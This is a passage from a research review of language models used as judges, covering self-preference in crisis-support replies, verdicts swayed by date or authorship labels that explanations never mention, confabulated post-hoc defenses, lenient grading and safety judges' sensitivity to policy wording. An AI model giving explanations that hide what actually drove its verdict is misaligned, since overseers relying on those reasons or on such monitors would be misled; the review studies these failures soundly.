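This is surprising if the models choose by anything like the clinicians' rubric. The reference meets nearly every criterion, whereas a typical model reply misses more than a quarter of them by weight. The replies that the models chose three times as often were therefore probably worse by the clinicians' rubric, even though they met the one criterion in question. Something about the references must make the models less likely to choose them, and Rein and colleagues suggest that it is partly their register.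 A text written to satisfy a checklist may read differently from one written to answer a person, although the paper does not identify which features matter.

For this reason the researchers treat 85.0% as an upper bound on standard divergence. If models recognised compliance in another model's reply as often as in the reference, the gap in arm C would be around 62 points. This figure is rough because the 34.0% is a rate of choices and the 96% is a share of weight. The gap is still large, and models prefer their own non-compliant reply about two times in three.

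The models' preference for their own replies also usually can't be explained by those replies making up for the failed criterion on others. The reference meets nearly all the criteria, so in most pairs it will do at least as well on every criterion and better on the failed one, and the weights will make no difference. If the models had a good reason to prefer their own replies, it must usually be something the rubric leaves out or a disagreement about whether its criteria are desirable at all.

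### An unused standard or a different one?

When a model can identify which reply names the crisis line but still prefers the other one, there are two possible explanations. The model may treat naming the line as important but fail to consider it unless someone mentions it. Or it may consider the crisis line and judge the message better without it, which would be a different standard. A reminder might fix the first problem, but the second requires a decision about which standard is correct.

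In arm B, a model only has to identify which reply satisfies a given sentence, and it can do that even for a criterion it considers irrelevant or harmful. If the criterion were "contains a joke", a competent model would find the reply with the joke and, in a crisis conversation, rightly prefer the other one. Correct answers in arm B show that the models understand the clinicians' standard, but not that they share it. The 85.0% therefore can't be taken as the share of failures in which models ignored something they knew.

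The models' explanations are more informative. In arm A, the models had to say what the better message did differently, and Rein and colleagues used a classifier to check 9,592 of these explanations for explicit statements that the omission was right. It found such a defense in 39.4% of cases for resources, 34.3% for identification, 33.6% for de-escalation, 17.9% for disclaimers and 5.3% for compassion. In a check of 18 explanations, the classifier agreed with a manual reading on every defense. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

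For resources, identification and de-escalation, then, models seem to apply a different standard in a substantial minority of cases. Standard divergence is nearly as common for compassion, at 77.3%, but models almost never argue that the compassionate element should be absent. They may not be using the standard, or they may believe their own replies were already compassionate enough, or prefer them for unrelated reasons.

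The absence of a defense also doesn't show that the model overlooked the criterion. A model that has just chosen its own reply will naturally describe the reply's strengths and has little reason to mention what the reply lacks. To find out whether the model noticed the omission, someone would have to ask about it directly.

A model can also make up a defense after the choice. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), an experimenter told DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, that it had preferred the response it had rejected. The model noticed the false claim in 99 of 100 cases. In one case where its preference had been weak, it accepted the claim and praised as clear and relevant a response that it had just called unhelpful and repetitive. The pilot shows that a model can fluently defend a standard it did not apply, but not that this is common. The models in arm A were explaining choices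 they had really made.

Arm F tests whether a model can produce a missing behavior after identifying it. It used 300 conversations in which the model had preferred the reference and named the missing behavior. The researchers gave the model its description of that behavior and asked for the reply it would now send. The new reply met the criterion 53.2% of the time, or 54.5% excluding judges from the model's vendor.

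This figure shouldn't be applied to the 85.0%, because the conversations in arm F were those where the model and clinician already agreed. Even in those conversations, almost half the new replies failed. Choosing a good reply is easier than writing one, since the choice includes a finished example. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should let a user's remembered preferences shape its answer, describes a similar pattern. A model may choose the right reply both when a preference applies and when it doesn't, but follow the preference in both cases when it writes the answers itself. So some omissions probably come from difficulty in writing and would persist even if the model's standard matched the clinician's.

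Adding the missing crisis line to the model's own reply and asking the model which version is better would help to separate the two readings. If the model consistently chooses the original, it is treating the crisis line as a defect, as we would expect if it applied a different standard. If it consistently chooses the edited version, it does give the criterion some weight, and other features of the reference outweighed it in arm A. If it has no consistent preference, it is ignoring the criterion, and one could then ask it whether a reply to this user should name a crisis line. A yes would be good evidence that the model has a standard it doesn't use.

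The evidence that models apply a different standard is currently stronger than the evidence that they don't use the one they can state, mainly because they so often volunteer a defense on resources and de-escalation. But in every dimension most explanations contain no defense, and the probe cannot show which interpretation applies to those cases.

### Whose standard is right?

If the models do have a different standard, it isn't necessarily wrong. The probe compares the models' choices with criteria that clinicians wrote, but no clinicians chose between the same pairs of replies. Each rubric is also largely one clinician's work, though others reviewed it.

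Three clinicians agreed fairly well when they checked replies against individual criteria. Pairs of them gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time on average, and 89.5% of the time for resources. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64. They also said whether they would send each of 492 replies, which is much closer to the models' task in arm A. On that question kappa was about 0.05, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

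There is also only a weak link between how many criteria clinicians think a reply meets and whether they would send it. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's own count, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not send. If a model departs from the rubric when it picks the better reply, clinicians seem to do the same.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of consensus among psychiatrists. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 responses to mental health prompts on eight factors. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, which newer models have since replaced. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm.

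In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A clinician who prioritises engagement might prefer a warm reply with a general suggestion to seek help over one that goes straight to a hotline. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common each approach is, but their interviews show that trained people can have reasons for disagreeing with a rubric.

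Clinicians agreed on the identification criteria, for example, only 75.1% of the time, the lowest figure for any dimension. Rein and colleagues trace the disagreement to their guidelines, which left open whether a reply must state the danger to meet a criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt", or whether acting on it is enough. If a model prefers its own reply because that reply acts on the danger without naming it, its judgment would match that of some clinicians but not others.

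Other clinician-written standards have different emphases. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, with values from −10 for harmful behavior to 10 for beneficial behavior. The criteria cover respect for the user's autonomy and whether the reply matches the urgency of the situation. Over half of the 1,215 conversations are not acute, and in many of those a prominent crisis line might well count against a reply. The case for naming a crisis line is stronger in DistressBench, which consists entirely of suicide and self-harm scenarios.

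Whether the clinicians' criteria are right depends on what happens to people who receive the replies, and there is little evidence on that. Some people have contacted Crisis Text Line after a chatbot told them about it, but a representative of the service told TIME that it is still unclear how effective such referrals are, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*.

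### Similar tests in other domains

No study outside crisis support appears to have run the same test, in which a model compares its own failed response with a compliant one, first without a criterion and then with an expert's criterion. It is therefore unclear whether an 85-point gap is typical or specific to crisis support, where experts disagree.

Some designs come close to testing this. Cao and colleagues also asked about attributes and the overall winner separately, but no one had specified in advance which attribute should decide a given pair, so a judge could go against one of its own attribute ratings without violating any standard.

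*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models explicit criteria, some favoring the response that most people had preferred and some favoring the other response. The models were noticeably less accurate on criteria that went against the majority. The paper attributes this to training that instills majority preferences. Such training could give a model a standard that differs from an expert's.

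*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences that models state with the ones they reveal in moral dilemmas. In one version, the models could answer "equal" or "depends" as well as choosing an action. The same options would be useful in arm A, where a model had to name a winner even if it judged two replies to be about equal. If it broke such ties in favor of its own writing, the result would look like a stable preference.

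The probe might be worth repeating on legal work. The due diligence rubrics that Karkehabadi and colleagues used already contain criteria from senior practitioners, and people probably disagree less about whether a vendor memo should state the total contract value than about how to answer someone in crisis. If models still preferred their own memos that omitted the figure, a defensible difference in standards would be much less likely to explain the preference.

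## What do a judge's choices follow when they depart from its stated reasons?

When a model prefers the crisis reply without the hotline, another quality of that reply presumably outweighed the omission. Researchers can look for that quality in the model's explanation or in its choices over many pairs, which can show what the model tends to reward regardless of the reasons it gives.

### Inferring priorities from choices

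Cao and colleagues took the second approach. In *JudgeProfile*, they looked for a set of weights that would predict each judge's overall choices from its comparisons of the two responses on 87 attributes, using a logistic regression:

Pr(*y*ⱼ = A | **d**ⱼ) ≈ σ(*b*ⱼ + **w**ⱼ · **d**ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the overall choice of judge *j*, and **d**ⱼ is the list of attribute comparisons for the pair. The list **w**ⱼ holds one weight per attribute, and the dot means multiplying each comparison by its weight and adding the results. The constant *b*ⱼ measures any lean towards response A that the attributes do not explain. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50%.

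Two judges can agree about which answer has more of each attribute and still tend to choose different winners, because they weight the attributes differently. In the home-workout comparison, which split the judges, all of them found B more specific, and all 18 that were consistent about insightfulness found A more insightful. An attribute scores +1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does, and *b*ⱼ is set to 0 here. A judge with a weight of 1.0 on specificity and 0.4 on insightfulness (invented figures) gets a total of −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 and picks A with a probability of 35%. A judge with the two weights swapped gets +0.6 and picks A with a probability of 65%.

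Fitted weights can vary by chance with the sample, so Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights on separate halves of the data and compared the results. Split-half reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.609. Sampling error alone would lower that correlation only to about 0.95, so most of the shortfall seems to reflect real differences in what the judges reward.

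Those weights depend on each judge's own attribute comparisons, which also vary a little. When the researchers used the same comparisons for every judge, the correlation between judges fell slightly, to 0.575. The model predicted the judges' choices about equally well with shared comparisons as with their own, with accuracies of 0.820 and 0.822. This suggests that the weights don't mostly reflect a halo effect, in which a judge first prefers A and then rates A higher on everything. If they did, replacing a judge's own comparisons with shared ones should have made its choices harder to predict.

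A check that uses no fitted weights supports the same conclusion. The researchers selected cases in which two judges gave definite comparisons on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of those cases.

The weights also show that Gemma-4-31B rewards following instructions more than correctness, and that the older Gemma-3-27B rewards empathy more than correctness. But attributes tend to occur together. A response that follows the instructions is often also correct, so the regression may assign part of one attribute's influence to the other. A low weight on correctness therefore doesn't prove that a judge would ignore an error if nothing else changed. The regression also fails to predict almost one in five choices, and it assumes that an attribute has the same weight whatever the user asked. If a judge valued empathy in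 a conversation about grief but ignored it in a coding question, the regression would give empathy a middling weight that fits neither case.

### Can new weights change the verdict?

If judges detect the relevant qualities but weigh them differently from the people whose standard they are meant to apply, changing the weights should bring their verdicts closer to that standard. Cao and colleagues tested this on 17 datasets whose labels for the preferred response came from people, another AI or a benchmark. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed, fitted new weights to three quarters of the labels in each dataset, and tested those weights on the rest.

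This reweighting raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the gain came from RM-Bench, a dataset where clear style differences make the labels unusually easy to predict. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points.

The researchers also compared reweighting with two other ways of adapting a judge. For fine-tuning, they trained the judge itself on the labels, updating only a small number of parameters. For rubric prompting, they added the six most heavily weighted attributes to the judge's instructions. The table shows percent agreement with the held-out labels.

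| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Rubric prompting, six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
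| Fine-tuning, all training labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all training labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

Reweighting is clearly better than fine-tuning when there are few labels, but with all the labels, fine-tuning does better on the three Qwen judges. The paper's abstract claims that reweighting outperforms fine-tuning without mentioning that this depends on the number of labels. The fine-tuned Qwen judges presumably learned something that fixed comparisons and a single set of weights cannot express.

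Reweighting beat rubric prompting on three judges and tied on the fourth. However, reweighting six attributes requires comparing the responses on each attribute in both orders, which takes 12 calls per pair, while a judge with a rubric can answer in one. Some of the advantage might come from the extra calls rather than from explicit weights.

Although the rubric gave no weights, Cao and colleagues checked whether it changed the judges' priorities. They compared the weights implied by the judges' new choices with the weights that best fit the labels. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 51 to 72 and Qwen3.5-9B from 60 to 74, while Llama-4-Scout barely changed. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 59 to 54, although its verdicts became more accurate. Naming attributes seems to shift a judge's priorities, but not reliably in the intended direction.

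These results support the idea that judges can recognise qualities that they give too little weight when choosing, at least by the standard of a given dataset. That standard varies a good deal, and no single set of weights would suit both the datasets Nectar, where the preferred response tends to be wordier, and PPE Best-of-K, where it tends to be less wordy.

### Stated and revealed preferences

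The weights in *JudgeProfile* are what economists call revealed preferences: they are inferred from the judges' choices, not from their stated preferences. Cao and colleagues did not ask the judges which attributes they thought should matter, so the data cannot show whether a judge that rewards empathy over correctness would endorse doing so.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles models endorse with the choices they make, but for general decisions such as investments and moral dilemmas, not for judging responses. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced, to endorse or reject a principle in ten paraphrases, and then to make choices in specific scenarios. They measured deviation as the absolute difference between how often a model endorsed the principle and how often it chose accordingly. For example, a model that endorsed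 a principle in 9 of 10 paraphrases and followed it in half of the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation over 23 principles was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

Some of that deviation may come from the questions. One base prompt asks whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, and the matching scenario asks the model, in the role of Peter, which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people behave one way and have Peter behave another without contradicting itself. In another scenario, the model has to call a nurse "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A better test for judges would hold the responses fixed and change something that the judge's reasons should mention if it affects the choice.

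### Labels that move verdicts

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how made-up labels affect the choices of two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that Reddit users wrote for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Two sentences followed each pair and gave each response a date or an author. One response might be labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, or one as written by a human and the other by a language model. The judge named the better response and briefly explained its choice. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the responses unchanged and asked again.

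The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but the figures it reports are differences between two selection rates. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. If 35% of verdicts had moved towards the newer date and 5% away from it, 40% would have changed, but the reported shift would still be 30 points. The net figure can therefore understate how many verdicts the labels changed, but it shows the direction of the shift, and random changes tend to cancel out.

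The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label, was zero for both judges in every condition. Their explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of a response's author. All six judges are now old models. The table gives the shift in points for four of them, with the acknowledgment rate in brackets. A positive shift is toward the response labeled with the newer date or a human author.

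| Judge | Date, ELI5 | Date, LitBench | Human or model, ELI5 | Human or model, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 6 (0%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 6 (0%) | 7 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 (0%) | 14 (0%) | 6 (0%) | 11 (0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 (57%) | 29 (5%) | 7 (2%) | 25 (0%) |

The other two judges' choices also shifted strongly. On the stories, the date moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, though its explanations never mentioned it. Gemma-3-27B shifted by 45 points towards stories with a human author and mentioned the author in 1.5% of its explanations. Education labels had some of the largest effects, up to 74 points for Qwen3-235B on LitBench. With 100 pairs per condition, chance could easily produce shifts of 6 or 7 points, but not 30 or 70.

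Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the labels have stronger effects on stories than on factual answers in nearly every category. Their table supports this for authorship, but the date moved all four judges, and Gemma-3-27B too, more on ELI5 than on stories. Judges may have treated the date as weak evidence about accuracy, since an explanation written in 1950 may well be out of date, while a story doesn't become inaccurate with age. If so, they treated the date as relevant, and one might expect them to mention it.

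Judges do not react to every label. Gender and ethnicity labels moved verdicts by at most 8 points in either direction, with no consistent pattern across judges. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, even though the label shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points respectively. A judge can evidently mention a label that has no measurable effect on its verdicts and omit one that changes many of them.

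### Does a reason have to list every cause?

People don't list every cause of a choice either. A teacher explaining a grade will discuss the essay, not the fact that it was last in the pile. The prompt in these experiments asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A date does not make a response better, so a judge that followed the instruction literally would have no reason to mention it.

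The prompt's format also made omissions likely, because it asked for the selected response first and the reason second. Language models generate text in order, so if the judge followed the format, it had already given its verdict when it began to explain it. The explanation is therefore closer to a defense of the verdict than to a record of how the judge reached it. A reason written before the verdict might mention the label more often, though neither paper tested this.

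The acknowledgment rate also includes explanations for verdicts that the label did not change. If a label changes 6 verdicts in 100, most explanations that omit it omit something that made no difference. Measuring acknowledgment only where the verdict changed would be more informative. For Qwen3-235B on ELI5, a rate of 57% and a shift of 32 points could mean that it mentioned the date in its explanations for all the verdicts the date changed, or for fewer than half of them.

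The date labels must have changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on ELI5, and none of its explanations mentions them. In each of those pairs, it read the same two texts twice and chose a different one the second time, so the texts' clarity and completeness can't explain the change.

The omission therefore isn't evidence of concealment, and "never admits" in the title of the 2026 paper suggests more than the experiment can show. But someone who checks a judge's explanations for improper influences will miss ones of this size.

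A fairer test of what judges can report would ask them directly whether the label affected the verdict, and compare their answers when the verdict changed with their answers when it did not. The same question is worth asking about other cues in the context, such as a score from an earlier judgment.

### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges still react to irrelevant features, but mostly to different ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B alongside two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The paper mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and no explanation. It adapted its tests from CALM, a collection of biases in judges.

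Each test changes one thing about a pair, such as the order of the responses or the tone of one of them. The researchers subtract the noise floor from the share of verdicts that change. If CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition and RR is the share that stay the same after the change, the excess is

*E* = CR − RR.

For example, if CR is 0.96 and RR is 0.86, the cue has changed 10 more verdicts in 100 than chance would. In one of the twelve tests, faulty reasoning is added to the better response, so the verdict should change. The excess in that test is the number of faults the judge overlooks.

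The median 2026 judge had an average excess of 9.7 per 100 across the twelve tests, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5 for the median typed decision model. By this measure, the newer judges are no steadier than GPT-4o. However, there has been a large change in which cues matter, which the average does not show. The last column of the table gives the median change, in points, in how often the 2026 judges chose the response with the cue.

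| Cue | Excess, GPT-4o | Excess, 2026 judges | Change for the response with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses swap places | 21 | 1 to 6 | Close to 0 |
| Name of a strong model on the worse response | 6 | 1 to 6 | +1 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 3 | 1 to 6 | +7 |
| Invented citation in the worse response | 12 | 9 to 32 | −22 |
| Invented citation in the better response | 14 | 26 to 35 | −36 |
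| Padding in the better response | 4 | 10 to 19 | −12 |
| Emotional tone in either response | 30 | 29 to 38 | −68 if better, −1 if worse |

The model names are the closest of these to an authorship label, and they hardly change the 2026 judges' choices. No test uses dates. These results don't establish that labels have stopped influencing judges, because CALM instructs the judge not to favor particular names and the earlier experiments' prompt did not. GPT-4o also reacted only mildly to the names.

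Features inside the responses have much larger effects, and they mostly count against the response that contains them. Adding a citation or padding to a response made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it more often, but it makes the 2026 judges choose it less often. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this penalty can look like good judgment. The 2026 judges' median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was in the worse response and fell to 31% when it was in the better one. CALM puts most of its cues in the worse response, so a judge that penalizes them will appear robust or even improved.

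It is less clear whether these reactions are errors. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so a careful human might also distrust a response that contained one. The emotional versions are harder to interpret, because both original responses in that test reach the correct answer and differ mainly in clarity and coherence. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and a fearful tone could make an explanation of a mathematics problem less clear. Lukassen and colleagues did no human checks beyond those that CALM's creators had reported, and they caution that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. The same rewrites tended to change the verdicts of different judges, and differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether verdicts changed. That would make sense if some rewrites had made the response worse and others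 had changed only its tone.

The researchers measured verdicts but not explanations, so their results don't show how often a 2026 judge mentions a cue that changed its verdict. They print one reply in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim that 90% of people prefer the worse response, dismisses it because popularity doesn't measure accuracy, and chooses the better response. A count of mentions would score this reply the same as one in which the judge mentioned the claim and followed it. Across the whole test, the claimed majorities still changed 6 more of Sonnet 5.5's verdicts per 100 than chance would have.

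### Naming an error and still scoring too high

Sometimes a judge identifies the decisive fault in its explanation but still gives the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, scored by expert graders. The judges received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with points for each step, and had to reason before scoring.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so every later step used the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and called it a "Major Error", but gave 11. It awarded credit for the later steps on the grounds that they followed sensibly from the mistake, and noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

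In another case, a student had to find when a sequence is geometric and then compute a sum. The student checked only the first few terms and left one term out of the sum. Gemini identified both errors and took off 1 point for the first and 3 for the second, for a score of 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

In these cases, unlike the ones with date labels, Gemini's scores follow its explanations, which give a lenient rule about carrying errors forward. That rule departs from the rubric, and anyone who compares the two can see where. In Cao and colleagues' terms, the judge perceived the error and gave it too little weight.

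The paper describes only four cases in detail, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been replaced, gave scores at least 2 points away from the expert's on 28.7% of the answers. The researchers reviewed 64 of these disagreements and attributed 26 to differences over how severely an error should count, but a case could fall in that category even if the judge never named the error. The rubric was clear enough for people to apply. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, 82% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by 2 points or more.

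Asking the judge to take more care led to more large scoring errors. Adding a verification step raised their share from 28.7% to 34.8%, and telling the judge to follow the student's reasoning before scoring raised it to 33.9%. Neither instruction specified how much to deduct for a student's mistake. Graded examples from the same problem do show this, but even with two in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus matched the expert's score on fewer than 40% of the answers.

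## Does a judge follow a criterion written into its instructions?

Capable judges usually follow a written criterion, in the sense that their verdicts change when its meaning changes. They follow it less reliably when it contradicts a fact they have learned or favors a response they would otherwise rank lower. Many judges also change some verdicts when only the wording or layout of their instructions changes.

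### Reversing the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed physician-written criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. They sampled 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma-7b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decide whether each reply met one criterion. They then had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite, checked the new versions by hand, and had Qwen judge the same replies again. All four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

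If the reversal works, a reply that meets the original criterion should fail the new one, and vice versa. Qwen's verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's.

| Qwen's two verdicts | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Met one version, failed the other | 168 | 322 |
| Failed both versions | 824 | 646 |
| Met both versions | 8 | 31 |

Failing both versions isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the criterion is "advises the user to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the user not to see a doctor". A reply that never mentions doctors fails both. A reply must meet exactly one version only if the reversed criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not advise the user to see a doctor". The paper gives no examples, so it is unclear which kind Mistral wrote. Meeting both versions is the only result that is contradictory under either kind of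 reversal, and it occurred for 0.8% and 3.1% of replies. Based on this test alone, the failure rate for Gemma's replies could therefore be anywhere between about 1% and 83%.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and changing the reply. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral wrote one reply to meet the criterion and another to violate it. Qwen judged both replies correctly in 37.7% of the pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave the two replies the same verdict. Random guessing would produce 25% for both correct and 25% for both incorrect, so Qwen did only somewhat better than chance. It accepted 59% of the replies meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Some of Mistral's replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but Qwen seems to have trouble telling whether a reply meets a criterion. If so, its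 verdicts are weak evidence of whether a more capable judge would follow one. Bagaria and colleagues state that model capacity is not the limitation, but they tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters.

Stronger judges do much better on a similar test. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o read pairs of responses that users had compared on the website LMArena. For each pair, it wrote one set of criteria to favor the first response and another to favor the second. A judge was then given one set at a time and chose between the responses, so the right choice depended entirely on the criteria.

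GPT-4.1 chose the response favored by the criteria 95.7% of the time when the original user had also preferred that response, and 89.3% of the time when the user had preferred the other one. Even if it never erred twice on the same pair, it followed both sets of criteria in at least 85.0% of pairs. The corresponding minimum for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 78.4%. Both models date from 2025 and have successors.

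This test has better judges, and GPT-4o wrote its criteria to distinguish the two responses being compared. A HealthBench criterion, by contrast, may concern something that a weak reply never mentions, in which case reversing it changes nothing.

### Loosening the standard

The clearest evidence that judges follow their instructions comes from experiments that change how strict a criterion is. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges of AI agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser. The judge reads a written safety policy and a log of what the agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe".

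Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy that cover the same risks. The strict policy uses "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Each judge applied both policies to 200 logs from ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent safety. The table also shows the noise floor and, in percentage points above it, the figures for two smaller changes to a base policy.

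| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Softer verbs only | Exceptions moved | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | −2.5 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 1.2 | −0.8 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.1 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 4.9 | 6.4 | 0.7% |

Switching the policy from strict to lenient changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. Random changes would have gone in both directions, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy.

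However, the direction of the changes doesn't show that the right verdicts changed, because a judge that became more permissive about everything would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku 4.5, and they can't both have applied the policies correctly. ASSEBench has separate human labels under a strict and a lenient standard, so a next step would be to check whether a judge changes its verdict on the same logs where the human labels differ.

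The judges responded much less to a small change in strictness. When Weng and colleagues changed only "must not" to "should avoid" in the policy, the number of changed verdicts stayed close to the noise floor for three of the five judges. That may be the right response, since one softer verb arguably makes little difference. But it means the large shifts come from a policy that is lenient throughout, so they don't show that judges notice small differences in strictness.

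### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A judge that follows a criterion should also give the same verdict when the criterion is reworded but means the same thing. Weng and colleagues tested this with three kinds of rewrite: rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions out of individual clauses into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite left the policy unchanged on six points, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

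For three of the four small judges, moving the exceptions changed 6 to 9 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Rearranging sentences had an even larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, changing 10.4 more per 100. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the group, none of the three rewrites changed more verdicts than repetition did.

In one log, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request. One judge rated this unsafe every time under the base policy, but rated it safe when the exceptions came first, even though none of them applied. The second verdict looks better, but putting the exceptions first should not have changed it.

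Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the three judges that reacted most to moved exceptions, a cosmetic change, still distinguish real changes from cosmetic ones, though imperfectly. Switching the policy from strict to lenient changed about five to seven times as many of their verdicts as moving the exceptions did, after subtracting the noise floor from both. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. How well a judge distinguishes them also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the small judges under the base policy and the least steady when the researchers repeated the test with a different policy.

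Adding irrelevant version numbers and review committee notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". Some of these changes are noise, but noise would not favor one direction. Weng and colleagues suggest that such details make a policy seem stricter.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on the scale but kept the descriptions in the same order, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that considers a response excellent should therefore give it 5 on the normal five-point scale and 1 on the reversed one. A reversed score of *s* converts to 6 − *s* on the normal scale, so the two scores should agree after conversion.

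To allow for chance, the researchers also had each judge score everything twice on the normal scale. As in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, they subtracted agreement after the change from agreement on repetition and called the result the deficit. On SummEval, exact agreement between the two scales was similar for Gemma-4-31B (0.808) and GPT-5.4 (0.819). But when the judges repeated the normal scale, agreement was 0.977 for Gemma and only 0.862 for GPT-5.4. Gemma's deficit is therefore 0.169 and GPT-5.4's is about 0.04, so most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was there even without a change to the scale.

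Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found a deficit above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 25 of them, the deficit exceeded 0.02 and its confidence interval lay entirely above zero. GPT-4o-mini had the largest deficit on SummEval, at 0.249.

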